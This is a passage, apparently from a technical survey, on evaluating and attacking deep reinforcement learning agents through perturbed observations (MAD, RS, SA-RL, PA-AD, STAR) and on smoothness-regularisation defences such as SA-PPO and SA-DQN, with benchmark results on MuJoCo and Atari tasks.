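In the results of Li, Lv and colleagues, SA-RL did the most damage on Hopper and PA-AD did the most on Ant. Without SA-RL, their lowest Hopper return would have been 756, nearly ten times the return under SA-RL.

### What tests can show about the worst case

Return under attack always refers to a particular attack. The usual summary is the lowest return over the set of attacks tried, which for the Hopper agent is 79. Let J(π, ν) be the average return of policy π against attacker ν, and let N be the set of attackers tested. Then

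min over ν in N of J(π, ν) ≥ min over all permitted ν of J(π, ν)

because the strongest attacker may not be in N. Any attack, however strong, therefore gives only an upper estimate of worst-case return. The Hopper agent's true worst case is about 79 or lower. A lower bound, a figure below which no permitted attacker can push the return, requires a proof, and such a proof is called a certificate. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two numbers.

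The gap between the upper estimate and the truth can vary from one policy to another. Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that work best against one agent often do poorly against another. A short, fixed list of attackers may therefore come close to the worst case for one policy but not for another, making the second policy look more robust than it is.

The inequality is guaranteed only for true averages, whereas a test estimates them from a limited number of episodes. The lowest of several thousand noisy estimates is probably low partly by luck. Rerunning the chosen attacker on fresh episodes removes this bias.

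Results also vary between training runs. Li, Lv and colleagues trained 17 agents by each method, ran the four less computationally demanding attacks on all of them and picked the median agent. They ran SA-RL and PA-AD only on that agent because these attacks need more computation. The spread they report for these two attacks therefore covers variation between episodes but not between training runs.

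### Relative loss and its faults

Relative loss is the share of the clean return that the attack removes:

relative loss = (clean return − return under attack) / clean return

For the Hopper agent, the relative loss is (3081 − 79)/3081 = 0.974, so the attack removed more than 97% of the return. The policy failed by both measures, return and relative loss. On Ant, the two measures can lead to different conclusions. The table lists four of Li, Lv and colleagues' Ant policies, with relative losses computed from the rounded averages (the paper prints 0.034 for ARPO and 0.539 for SA-PPO).

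| Ant policy | Clean return | Lowest return found | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5381 | −3107 | 1.577 |
| ARPO, trained only on worst-case return | 1709 | 1648 | 0.036 |
| SA-PPO, trained to act alike on nearby observations | 5367 | 2355 | 0.561 |
| BAR-PPO, trained both with and without an attacker | 5024 | 2825 | 0.438 |

ARPO lost only 61 points, and its relative loss is about a twelfth of BAR-PPO's. Yet BAR-PPO earned more under its worst attack than ARPO earned with no attack. An ant that stood still whatever it observed would earn about 1,000 points with or without an attack, so its relative loss would be zero even though the robot would be useless.

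Relative loss also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If the designer removed the one point per step that an ant earns for its torso height, the ants could move exactly as before and still have higher relative losses. Provided both agents still completed their episodes, ARPO's would rise from 0.036 to 0.086 and BAR-PPO's from 0.438 to 0.546. Relative loss exceeds 1 when the return under attack is negative, as it was for ordinary PPO. It is 2 for a Pong agent that falls from 21 to −21, and it is undefined for an agent whose clean return is zero.

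The loss in return from an attack can even be negative. ARPO's Hopper agent earned 2101 without an attack and 3156 under the critic attack. A mediocre policy can exceed its clean return because a disturbance may happen to improve its actions.

### Harm that the return does not capture

Fan and colleagues note from earlier studies that a controller under attack can break safety rules without earning less reward, so they count safety costs separately. The total can be misleading when an attack ends the episode early. Suppose one attack causes a violation on 5% of steps over a full episode of 1,000 steps, and another causes one on 30% of steps but crashes the vehicle after 100 steps. The totals are 50 and 30, so the attack that crashes the vehicle looks milder. Fan and colleagues therefore also report violations per step and the share of episodes that end early.

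Time to failure is the number of steps before a specified event, such as a fall. It can be estimated only roughly from returns. If the unattacked Hopper agent lasts 1,000 steps, it earns about 3 points per step, and at that rate it would collect 79 points in about 26 steps. Some episodes end without a failure, and averaging time to failure over only the others would make a policy that rarely fails look as bad as one that always does. The share of episodes still free of failure after 10, 100 or 1,000 steps is therefore a better measure to report.

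An attacker may also have a specific goal, such as bringing a vehicle to a chosen place. The natural measure is then the share of episodes in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, compared with the share in which it does so without an attack. Counting the steps at which the agent takes the attacker's preferred action is less informative, since an agent can take most of those actions and still not end up where the attacker wanted it.

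### Matching the measure to the question

Someone who has to choose a policy to deploy needs returns, both clean and under attack, and a guess at how common attacks will be. If a share q of episodes is under attack, the expected return is roughly

(1 − q) × clean return + q × lowest return found

On the Ant figures, SA-PPO is a better choice than BAR-PPO unless attackers are present in more than about 42% of episodes. ARPO is not the best choice at any value of q. The calculation treats the lowest returns found as the true worst cases, so a stronger attack on SA-PPO or BAR-PPO would move the threshold.

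Relative loss is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how sensitive a policy is to false observations, provided that the policies being compared have similar clean returns and the same reward scale. An operator who can switch a robot off needs the time to failure, because that is how long the operator has to notice the problem. For a vehicle near people, the violation rate matters more than any of these measures. If a thief could profit from steering the vehicle, so does the rate at which attacks produce the outcome the thief wants.

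### Return at more than one budget

All these figures measure damage at one value of ε. The sketch below shows the worst-case return of two hypothetical policies, A and B, at seven values of ε.

```
Return
5000 |  A     A
4000 |  B     B     B
3000 |              A     B
2000 |                          B
1000 |                    A           B
   0 |                          A     A    A,B
     +------------------------------------------
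        0    0.05  0.10  0.15  0.20  0.25  0.30   ε
```

A does better than B in a test at ε = 0.05, B does better at 0.15, and there is no measured difference between them at 0.30. Testing at a single budget would not show that A is better against small errors but then drops sharply, while B declines gradually.

The true worst-case return cannot rise as the perturbation budget ε grows, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If the lowest return in a set of tests rises with ε by more than noise can explain, the search at the larger budget missed a stronger attack.

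One can also start from an acceptable return and find the largest budget that preserves it. If the operator needs a return of at least 3000, A is good enough at ε = 0.10 and B at 0.15. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) likewise looks for the largest change in observation probabilities that keeps the worst-case loss below a chosen threshold. The survey by Schott and colleagues gives a similar pair of definitions for a single network output: the smallest input change that alters the output, or the largest output change within a given ε.

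Experiments suggest that a policy tested only at its training budget will perform close to its best. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues fine-tuned HalfCheetah agents against perturbations of one fixed size, measured in the ℓ2 norm, and then tested them at many sizes. Each agent held up near its training size but did much less well against clearly smaller or larger perturbations. Agents trained on a random mixture of sizes held up over a wider range. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, three training runs per setting and attacks that do not plan ahead.

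## Building strong attacks on a trained policy

The lowest return found in a test depends on how well the tester searched for attacks. The search can take as little as one gradient calculation per step, or it can involve training hundreds of separate attackers. In every case the policy is fixed, and the attacker chooses an observation o from B(s) at each step.

### Attacks on one decision at a time

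The simplest attack makes the agent's best action less likely. Let a⁺ be the action that the policy prefers in the true state s. The attacker's objective is to

minimise π(a⁺ | o) over o in B(s)

and FGSM or a few steps of PGD will usually find a good o. Huang and colleagues ran this attack on Atari agents in 2017. It needs the policy's gradients and a list of separate actions, so it does not carry over directly to a robot that sets continuous torques. In 2020 Korkmaz added momentum, which means that each gradient step keeps part of the previous step's direction. Sun and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 Atari agents, seven trained with DQN and six with A2C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Momentum never made the attack weaker and usually made it stronger.

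Blocking the best action does little harm if the second-best is nearly as good. In 2018 Pattanaik and colleagues therefore proposed the critic attack, which steers the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. (The critic is the network that estimates values during training.) For continuous actions, the objective is to

minimise Q(s, π(o)) over o in B(s)

where π(o) is the action that the policy takes when it observes o. The attacker starts from o = s, works out how Q changes as o changes, moves o a short way in the direction that lowers Q, brings it back into B(s) and repeats. The true state s stays in the first position because that is where the action will take effect. The original version put the altered observation in both positions, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that correcting this made the attack more successful.

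A poorly trained critic, or one with misleading gradients, sends the attack in the wrong direction. PPO learns V but not Q, so Zhang and colleagues attacked it by looking for the observation with the lowest V(o). Such an observation makes the agent's situation look bad, but the agent may still respond to it harmlessly. Their critic attack lowered a Walker2d agent's score only from 4620 to 4589.

They proposed two attacks that do not use the agent's critic. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack learns its own Q. Sarsa is a standard way to estimate Q for a fixed policy and is named for the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action.

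1. The attacker runs the policy undisturbed and records s, a, r, s′ and a′ at each step.
2. It trains a network Q to minimise

   Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

3. It uses this Q in the critic attack.

The first sum makes Q agree with the recorded rewards. The second penalises Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, the network may contain steep drops in value that do not exist in the task, and the attack would follow them. Too large a λ would also flatten the real differences, so the attacker has to try several settings. Zhang and colleagues tried 30 settings per agent and reported the most damaging result.

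The maximal action difference attack, or MAD, uses no value estimate. It looks for the observation that changes the agent's action the most. Suppose the policy draws each part i of its action from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ(o) and a fixed standard deviation σᵢ. The objective is then to

maximise Σᵢ (μᵢ(o) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ² over o in B(s)

This sum reaches its minimum of zero at o = s, so its gradient is zero there and ordinary gradient steps would never leave the starting point. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the steps so that the search would move away from it. MAD needs only the policy network.

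MAD follows from their result that an attacker can do little harm to a policy whose actions barely change. But a large change in action doesn't always do much harm, because a very different action can be just as good. In 2020, MAD cut the return of an agent controlling Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 numbers in its observation, from 5271 to 1140, but it cut the Walker2d agent's return only from 4620 to 4469. RS cut the Humanoid agent's return to 1036 and the Walker2d agent's to 914.

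An attacker without access to the policy's gradients can train an imitator and attack that instead. Inkawhich and colleagues proposed this "snooping" attack in 2019. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested it by recording 100 episodes of each agent's states and actions and training a network to copy the agent. They then ran MAD on the copy and fed the altered observations to the real agent. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, this did about as much damage as running MAD on the agent itself.

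### Why these attacks miss traps

Sun and colleagues proved that each of the objectives above can lead to an attack that is not the strongest. One of their proofs uses a task with two decisions, and a version with invented numbers shows the problem.

The agent first chooses between a detour, which is worth 5, and a cliff path. On the path it either keeps its footing, which is worth 10, or falls, which is worth −10. Without an attacker, it takes the path with probability 0.7 and then keeps its footing with probability 0.9. The path is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and the agent's expected return is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. Suppose false observations can move the probability of taking the path anywhere between 0.4 and 1, and lower the probability that the agent keeps its footing to 0.4.

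| Attack | Chance of taking the path | Chance of keeping its footing | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Lower the best action, or critic attack | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Strongest attack | 1 | 0.4 | −2 |

At the first decision, the agent's Q-values are 8 for the path and 5 for the detour. An attack that makes the best action less likely and one that minimises Q therefore both push the agent towards the detour, where it is safe. The strongest attacker instead makes the agent even more likely to take the path, because the path is worth only −2 once the attacker can interfere there. MAD could push the agent either way, since 0.4 and 1 are equally far from 0.7.

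A more accurate critic would not help, because the Q-values in this example are already exact. They measure the agent's expected return if there are no further attacks after the current step. If the attacker had the Q-values of an agent under continued attack, minimising them at every step would give the strongest attack. Those values satisfy the Bellman equation for attacking a fixed policy, and finding them means solving the whole attack problem.

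### SA-RL: learning the perturbation

An attacker facing a fixed policy has an ordinary MDP to solve, so it can learn to plan ahead by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained such an attacker with PPO in 2021, and their method is now usually called SA-RL.

1. The attacker's network reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ, which has one number for each number in the observation.
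2. The attacker projects s + Δ into B(s), as PGD does.
3. The policy receives the result and acts, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The attacker stores s, Δ, the negated reward −r and the next state.
5. After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network so that perturbations followed by low returns for the agent become more likely.

In the cliff task, an SA-RL attacker could discover that helping the agent onto the path benefits the attacker one step later. The attacker needs the true states and the agent's rewards, and it has to run the agent for a very long time, but it doesn't need the policy's gradients or parameters. For agents with a memory, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a recurrent network too.

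SA-RL attackers are difficult to train. An untrained attacker adds something close to random noise, which many agents largely withstand, so its early episodes give it little information about which perturbations work. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers with 216 settings against a Walker2d agent with a clean return of 4472. Under most of these attackers, the agent's return stayed between 4000 and 4500, and only one attacker reduced it to between 1000 and 2000.

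A failed SA-RL run is therefore very weak evidence that a policy is robust. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each agent, varying the learning rate and how strongly they encouraged exploration, and reported the lowest return for each agent.

### PA-AD: learning which action to cause

A false observation can do harm only through the agent's action, so Sun and colleagues split their attack, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), into two parts. The director learns which change in behaviour would do the most damage in the long run, and the actor computes an observation that causes this change.

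For an agent such as a DQN, which always takes its top-rated action, one step goes like this:

1. The director reads the true state and picks a target action â, such as "move the paddle down".
2. The actor uses the policy's gradients to look for the observation in B(s) that puts â as far ahead of all other actions as possible.
3. The agent receives that observation and acts.
4. The director receives the negated reward and learns from it by any standard algorithm.

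Only the director learns. The actor solves a new optimisation problem at each time step, similar to a targeted attack on an image classifier. Sun and colleagues solved this problem with a single FGSM step.

The division makes the search far smaller. To attack an Atari agent, SA-RL has to learn to output 28,224 numbers, one for each pixel in four frames, while the director picks one of at most 18 actions. The director still has to read the whole image, so the division reduces the number of options in each state but not the number of states. For robots, the director outputs a target for each torque, and the actor looks for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to those targets. On Ant, the director outputs eight numbers instead of the 111 that SA-RL has to output.

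The attack is more elaborate when the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution. The director outputs one number for each action, and the numbers add up to zero. They give a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, raising some and lowering others. The actor then shifts the probabilities as far as it can in that direction. There is no need to try smaller shifts, because the expected outcome of a decision is the average of the actions' values, weighted by their probabilities. If a shift lowers that average, a longer shift in the same direction lowers it further.

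Finding the longest shift in exactly the requested direction is a hard optimisation problem, so Sun and colleagues relaxed it. Their actor maximises the length of the shift plus λ times a measure of how well its direction matches the requested one. The choice of λ made little difference, as the average return of an attacked Ant agent stayed between −2597 and −2239 for λ between 0.2 and 5.

Pushing the policy as far as possible also makes PA-AD stronger than SA-RL at the start of training. Even an untrained director changes the agent's actions a lot, so the attack begins at roughly the strength of MAD, while SA-RL begins at the strength of random noise. In the test with 216 settings on Walker2d, about a tenth of the PA-AD attackers left the agent with 500 to 1000 points and another tenth left it with 1000 to 2000.

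These proportions give a rough idea of how many runs a tester needs. If they held for randomly chosen settings, ten PA-AD runs would have an 89% chance of producing at least one attacker that brings the agent below 2000, while 200 SA-RL runs would have a 60% chance. Sun and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on one agent, and careful tuning can improve SA-RL's odds.

### What "optimal" means here

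Zhang and colleagues called SA-RL the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks. Sun and colleagues said an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every best solution to its objective is also a strongest attacker, and they proved that PA-AD has one. SA-RL also meets this condition. The per-step attacks do not, because even a perfect solution to their objectives can leave the agent with more return than a strongest attacker would, as in the cliff task.

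The definition does not ensure that training will find a best solution. With PA-AD, the director may learn a mediocre strategy, and a single FGSM step may fail to find an observation that would cause the target action. The relaxed version for randomised policies also lacks the guarantee. SA-RL has no actor to introduce errors, but its larger search is more likely to stop early.

In MountainCar, a small task with two numbers in the observation and a lowest possible score of −200, PA-AD brought a DQN agent down to −199.45. SA-RL reached only −128 in the same number of training steps. So even in a task this small, a perfect formulation did not guarantee finding the strongest attack. In CartPole, another small task, both attacks ended at the same return, which is consistent with both having found the strongest attack, though both could also have missed it.

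A per-step attack sometimes does more damage than a learned one. Zhang and colleagues attacked an undefended Walker2d agent with a recurrent network. The per-step RS attack cut its average return from 2785 to 1259, while the best learned attack, SA-RL, cut it to 1523. The returns varied widely between episodes, so the difference may be partly chance, but the result is still a reason to keep per-step attacks, which need less compute, in a test.

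### The results of 2021

The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents. Sun and colleagues used the same budgets to attack the agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained, and reported the result for the strongest of 50 PA-AD attackers.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3167 | 4472 | 7117 | 5687 |
| Random noise | 2101 | 3007 | 5486 | 5261 |
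| Critic | 1464 | 3424 | 5761 | 4934 |
| Snooping | 2234 | 2786 | 1637 | 3668 |
| MAD | 1410 | 2869 | 1836 | 1759 |
| RS | 794 | 1336 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2580 |

On Ant, RS cut the agent's total reward to nearly zero, and the learned attackers made it negative. The gap between SA-RL and PA-AD was also largest on Ant, which has by far the longest observation of the four. This fits the argument about the size of the search. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was stronger, so PA-AD missed the strongest attack on that agent, unless the difference came from variation between episodes.

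Whether SA-RL or PA-AD is the stronger attack can depend on the agent. On the Hopper agent that Li, Lv and colleagues tested, SA-RL did far more damage than PA-AD.

The differences were much greater on Atari. Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of ordinary DQN agents over 1,000 episodes, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Attack | Pong, ε = 0.0002 | Boxing, ε = 0.001 | RoadRunner, ε = 0.0005 | Seaquest, ε = 0.0005 |
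|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 96 | 46,278 | 10,650 |
| Random noise | 21 | 95 | 44,725 | 8,177 |
| Lower the best action | −10 | 53 | 17,012 | 3,820 |
| The same with momentum | −14 | 52 | 15,823 | 2,337 |
| Steer to the lowest Q | 14 | 88 | 5,765 | 6,468 |
| MAD | 15 | 95 | 36,074 | 5,718 |
| SA-RL | 20 | 94 | 43,615 | 8,152 |
| PA-AD | −21 | 19 | 0 | 2,304 |

After training for 5 million frames, the same number as PA-AD, SA-RL did about as little damage as random noise. This makes it a poor choice for attacks on images with an ordinary amount of compute, though it might do better with far more training. In Pong, one FGSM step per frame, which requires no training, lowered the score by 30 points more than SA-RL did.

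No per-step attack objective was best in every game. Steering the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value was the strongest in RoadRunner, but in Pong and Boxing it was weaker than blocking the agent's best action, possibly because forcing one particular action is harder than preventing one. All 13 Atari agents had their lowest return under PA-AD, though in Seaquest that return was only 33 points lower than under an attack that needs no training.

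It is surprising that a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level, is enough to lose every point. Sun and colleagues compared a Pong DQN with an image classifier of similar design. They used 100 steps of PGD with ε = 0.005 to try to force each network to produce randomly chosen wrong outputs. They succeeded every time on the DQN and 15% of the time on the classifier.

They explain the difference by how the networks learn. Training rewards a classifier for scoring the correct label far above the others, but it rewards a DQN only for estimating Q accurately. In many situations the true values of different actions are close together, so a small error in the estimates can change which action has the highest estimate.

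### Attacking only a few steps

An attacker who wants to avoid notice may prefer to act rarely. Suppose it may alter the observation at no more than k steps. Let V(s, k) be the agent's return from state s when the attacker has k alterations left and uses them as well as possible. At each step the attacker can wait, which gives

Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, k) ]

or attack, which gives

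min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, k − 1) ]

V(s, k) is the smaller of the two, and V(s, 0) is the ordinary clean value. So the attacker saves an alteration whenever it would do more damage later.

In the cliff task with k = 1, an attacker who alters the first observation can lower the agent's return from 7.1 only to 6.2. If the attacker instead waits until the agent is on the path, the expected return is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 = 0.1. One false observation at that point therefore does more harm than the critic attack does with two.

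For large tasks, an attacker needs a shortcut for recognising when an attack would matter most. One option is to use the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, which is 3 at the first decision in the cliff task and 20 at the second. Kos and Song's 2017 attack on Pong used the agent's value function for a similar purpose.

Lin and colleagues extended the idea in the same year with two attacks. Their strategically timed attack alters the observation only at key decisions, and it had a high success rate with few alterations. The other attack lures the agent to a state the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues say it planned the route with a generative model, a network that predicts what will come next. Luring avoids the short-sightedness of the critic attack, but the attacker has to choose a suitable target state, and prediction errors can make the plan fail.

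An attacker that uses the Q-value gap to choose when to attack can miss decisions that become dangerous only if it attacks again later, because Q-values estimate the agent's return without further interference. A learned attacker can avoid this if its state includes the number of alterations left and it can choose to do nothing.

### Choosing which parts of the observation to alter

Attackers can also concentrate on particular parts of the observation. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect on a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. An attack that spread the perturbation evenly over all the sensor readings pushed the robot slightly off course, but it still reached the goal. Concentrating the same perturbation budget on readings from the front made the robot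 run into hazards and never reach the goal.

Concentrating the changes on a few numbers in the observation can strengthen an attack with an ℓ2 budget, but not one with an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, so changing some numbers less allows larger changes to others. Suppose an observation has 100 numbers, and only four affect the agent's action, all equally. Spreading an ℓ2 budget of ε evenly changes every number by ε/10, so the four useful changes add up to 0.4ε. If the attacker uses the whole budget on those four, each changes by ε/2 and the total is 2ε, five times as much. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can already change every number by the full ε. Leaving some numbers alone makes the attack less conspicuous, but it doesn't allow larger changes to the others, so it cannot make the strongest attack stronger.

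Zhang, Duan and colleagues object to choosing the important numbers by how strongly the policy's output reacts to them. They say this has the same fault as MAD, since the agent may switch to another action that is just as good in the long run. Their method, STAR, instead learns a soft mask that scales down the perturbation on parts of the observation that contribute little to the attack.

STAR's second component is a training objective based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The attacker gets extra reward when its perturbations, the states and the agent's actions depend strongly on one another. This encourages it to drive the agent into a wide range of states, including some where the policy may be weak, which could help with the exploration problem that limits SA-RL. But an attacker with two goals may do less damage in order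 to reach more varied states, so the best solution to the combined objective need not be the strongest attack.

Zhang and colleagues report that STAR did more damage than the attacks they compared it with. It requires full access to the policy, so a tester can use it alongside PA-AD but not in place of SA-RL.

### Which attack to use

It makes sense to start with attacks that take little compute, such as MAD and RS. If either one sharply reduces the agent's return, the policy is fragile and the tester doesn't need to train an attacker. Surviving both is only weak evidence of robustness, so the next step is to run learned attacks.

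Training one attacker takes only a few hours on a consumer graphics card. On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, released in 2018, Sun and colleagues needed an average of 4.88 hours for an SA-RL attacker on Ant and 3.76 hours for a PA-AD attacker. But training 200 SA-RL attackers one after another on that card would take about 41 days, and training 50 PA-AD attackers would take about 8 days. The runs are independent, so a tester with more cards can finish sooner.

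A tester with full access should run both learned attacks and keep the lower return, since neither is always stronger. SA-RL is the direct choice for a tester without access to the policy's gradients. As an alternative, Sun and colleagues suggest training a substitute agent on the same task, running PA-AD on the substitute and showing the resulting observations to the real agent. They did not test this, and their optimality result does not cover it.

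| Attack | Access it needs | Where it fits best | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the best action | Policy gradients | Images, separate actions | One to ten gradient steps per decision |
| Critic | Policy gradients and a trained Q | Agents whose Q is reliable | A few gradient steps per decision |
| MAD | Policy gradients | A quick first test on any task | A few gradient steps per decision |
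| Snooping | Recorded states and actions | No access to the policy or rewards | Training one imitator |
| RS | Policy gradients and recorded rewards | Continuous actions | Training about 30 Q-networks |
| SA-RL | True states, rewards and many trial episodes | Short observations, no gradients | Training 100 to 200 attackers |
| PA-AD | The same as SA-RL, plus policy gradients | Images or long observations, fewer actions | Training about 50 attackers |
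| STAR | Full access to the policy | A shared ℓ2 budget, few important readings | Training an attacker |
| Timed attack | A per-step attack and a way to rank moments | A limit on the number of altered steps | Little more than the per-step attack |

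## Training a policy to act alike on nearby observations

One defence against false observations is to train the policy so that its actions barely change within B(s). This method, called smoothness regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss without training an attacker. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave the standard argument for the penalty and built versions of it for three training algorithms.

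### The bound behind the penalty

The argument uses the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

The total variation distance between two action distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no action is possible under both. If a policy goes left with probability 0.7 on the true observation and 0.6 on a false one, and otherwise goes right, the distance is 0.1.

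Let V(s) be the policy's value without an attacker and V′(s) its value under the strongest attacker. Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues relates the loss in value to the largest distance within any perturbation set:

max over s of [V(s) − V′(s)] ≤ α · max over s and o in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|o))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy, one that does in state s what the original would do on observing ν(s). An existing theorem bounds the difference between the two policies' values. Part of the difference comes from worse actions in states the original policy would have visited anyway, which gives the 1 in the brackets. The rest comes from ending up in other states, which gives γ/(1 − γ)². This second term accounts for almost all of α when γ is close to 1.

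Suppose a policy sets a single torque by drawing it from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.5, and a false observation shifts the mean by 0.1. The exact total variation distance is about 0.08. For most distributions it is hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, using the inequality

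TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For two normal distributions with the same σ, the KL divergence is the squared shift divided by 2σ². Here that is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most √0.01 = 0.1.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2(1 + 9,900) = 19,802. By the theorem, the attacker can then cost the agent at most about 1,980. But all values in this task lie between −100 and 100, so the agent could never lose more than 200 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the designer would have to keep every shift of the mean below about 0.0005, a thousandth of the standard deviation.

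The bound is this large because in some tasks the agent cannot recover from a mistake. For example, an agent might earn 1 at every step until its first mistake and lose 1 at every step from then on. A policy that never makes a mistake has a value of 100. If false observations raise the chance of a mistake to 0.1 per step, the value falls to about −83. In a task where the agent can recover, the same change in its actions might barely lower the value. The theorem gives the same bound for both tasks because α depends only on γ and the largest reward.

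The same example shows that the published constant is slightly too small. If the attacker raises the chance of a mistake to 1 in 100,000, the agent loses 0.1998, which exceeds the formula's bound of 0.1980. The first part of the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Restoring it gives α = 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, or 20,000 instead of 19,802. The difference is too small to matter in practice. With either constant, the theorem is a reason to try the penalty but guarantees nothing at the scale of the benchmark tasks.

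### From the bound to a penalty

SA-PPO is PPO with this penalty added. If the policy draws each part i of its action from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the KL divergence leads to

penalty = ½ Σₛ max over o in B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(o) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus this penalty times a weight κ. Zhang and colleagues tried values of κ from 0.003 to 1. They also raised the budget ε gradually from zero to its full size, which it reached three quarters of the way through training.

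The theorem depends on the worst state anywhere, while the penalty sums over only the states that the agent visited during training. A policy can therefore have a small penalty and still change its actions sharply when it receives a false observation in a state it rarely visits. An attacker who plans ahead may be able to steer the agent into such a state.

The MAD attack searches for this same inner maximum. SA-PPO in effect trains the policy to withstand MAD, so a good score under MAD is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. One of the SA-PPO agents from 2020 scored 2997 on Hopper under MAD but 1403 under RS.

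Policies without randomness need a different penalty, because two actions that differ even slightly have a total variation distance of 1. For DDPG, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single continuous action, Zhang and colleagues imagined adding normally distributed noise to that action. The distance between the two noisy actions is then roughly proportional to the distance between the actions themselves, so the penalty is simply the largest change in action within B(s). (Their formula for this case uses a total variation twice the usual size, which only rescales the penalty's weight.)

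A DQN picks from a list, so a false observation either changes its choice or does not. Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value in the true state. The penalty in SA-DQN is

Σₛ max{ max over o in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(o, a) − Q(o, a*)], −c }

where c is a small positive number. The inner bracket is positive if some permitted observation makes another action look better than a*. It is negative if a* stays ahead on all of them. Once a* leads by at least c everywhere in B(s), the penalty stops at −c and has no further effect on training. This prevents the network from inflating the gaps between its Q-values without limit.

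This penalty only encourages the network to keep its current choice, a*, on nearby observations, whether or not a* is a good action. The network learns which actions are good from the ordinary DQN loss.

### Finding the worst nearby observation

Each of these penalties contains a maximum over B(s), and the training program has to estimate that maximum for every state it samples. It can do this in two ways.

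The first method is to search for the worst observation with gradients. SA-DQN can use PGD. For SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the same noisy gradient steps as in MAD, and found that ten steps were enough for PPO. Any such search may miss the worst observation, in which case training reduces a number smaller than the true maximum, and the maximum itself may stay large.

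The second way is to compute an upper bound on the maximum. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each unit in the network, layer by layer. These ranges are always valid but often too wide. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always 0, but interval bound propagation bounds each unit separately, so it gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

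Tighter methods replace each nonlinear unit with a convex region that contains its graph, and track how the units depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues combined these methods with interval bounds, because training on interval bounds alone is reputed to be unstable. If training lowers an upper bound to some level, the true maximum at the sampled states can be no higher. But a loose bound also penalises changes in action that no observation could cause.

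Under the strongest attack tried, PPO agents controlling Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid got higher returns when trained with SGLD than with convex bounds. The gap was widest on Humanoid, where the agent trained with SGLD scored 6,074 and the one trained with convex bounds scored 4,690. On Atari, convex bounds did better. In RoadRunner, under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 1/255, the agent trained with bounds scored 44,732 and the one trained with PGD scored 20,402. One possible reason is that a few gradient steps are enough to find harmful perturbations for a small robot controller but miss too many for a network that takes images as input.

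The bounds also take longer to compute. On one GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card, an ordinary DQN took about 15 hours to train, SA-DQN with a gradient search about 40, and SA-DQN with convex bounds about 50. The relative increase in training time is smaller for robots, because simulating the robot takes up most of that time.

### Limiting the slope everywhere

A stricter approach limits the policy's Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. For every pair of inputs,

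‖π(s) − π(o)‖ ≤ K ‖s − o‖

so an attacker with a budget of ε in the same norm can move the action by at most Kε. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on K. Three layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 8, provided that the activation functions between them do not stretch their inputs. Russo and Proutiere proposed a penalty of this kind in 2019, but according to Zhang and colleagues they applied it only to DQN agents with discrete actions.

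A Lipschitz limit, unlike SA-PPO's penalty, covers states that the agent never visited in training. But it also rules out sharp changes of action everywhere, including where the task requires them, such as the moment a robot's foot touches the ground. The limit can also still allow large changes in action. On Ant, the usual budget lets an attacker move the observation by 1.58 in the ℓ2 norm, so even a policy with K = 1 in that norm could change one torque by 1.58, on a scale from −1 to 1.

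### RADIAL: keeping the ranges of Q-values apart

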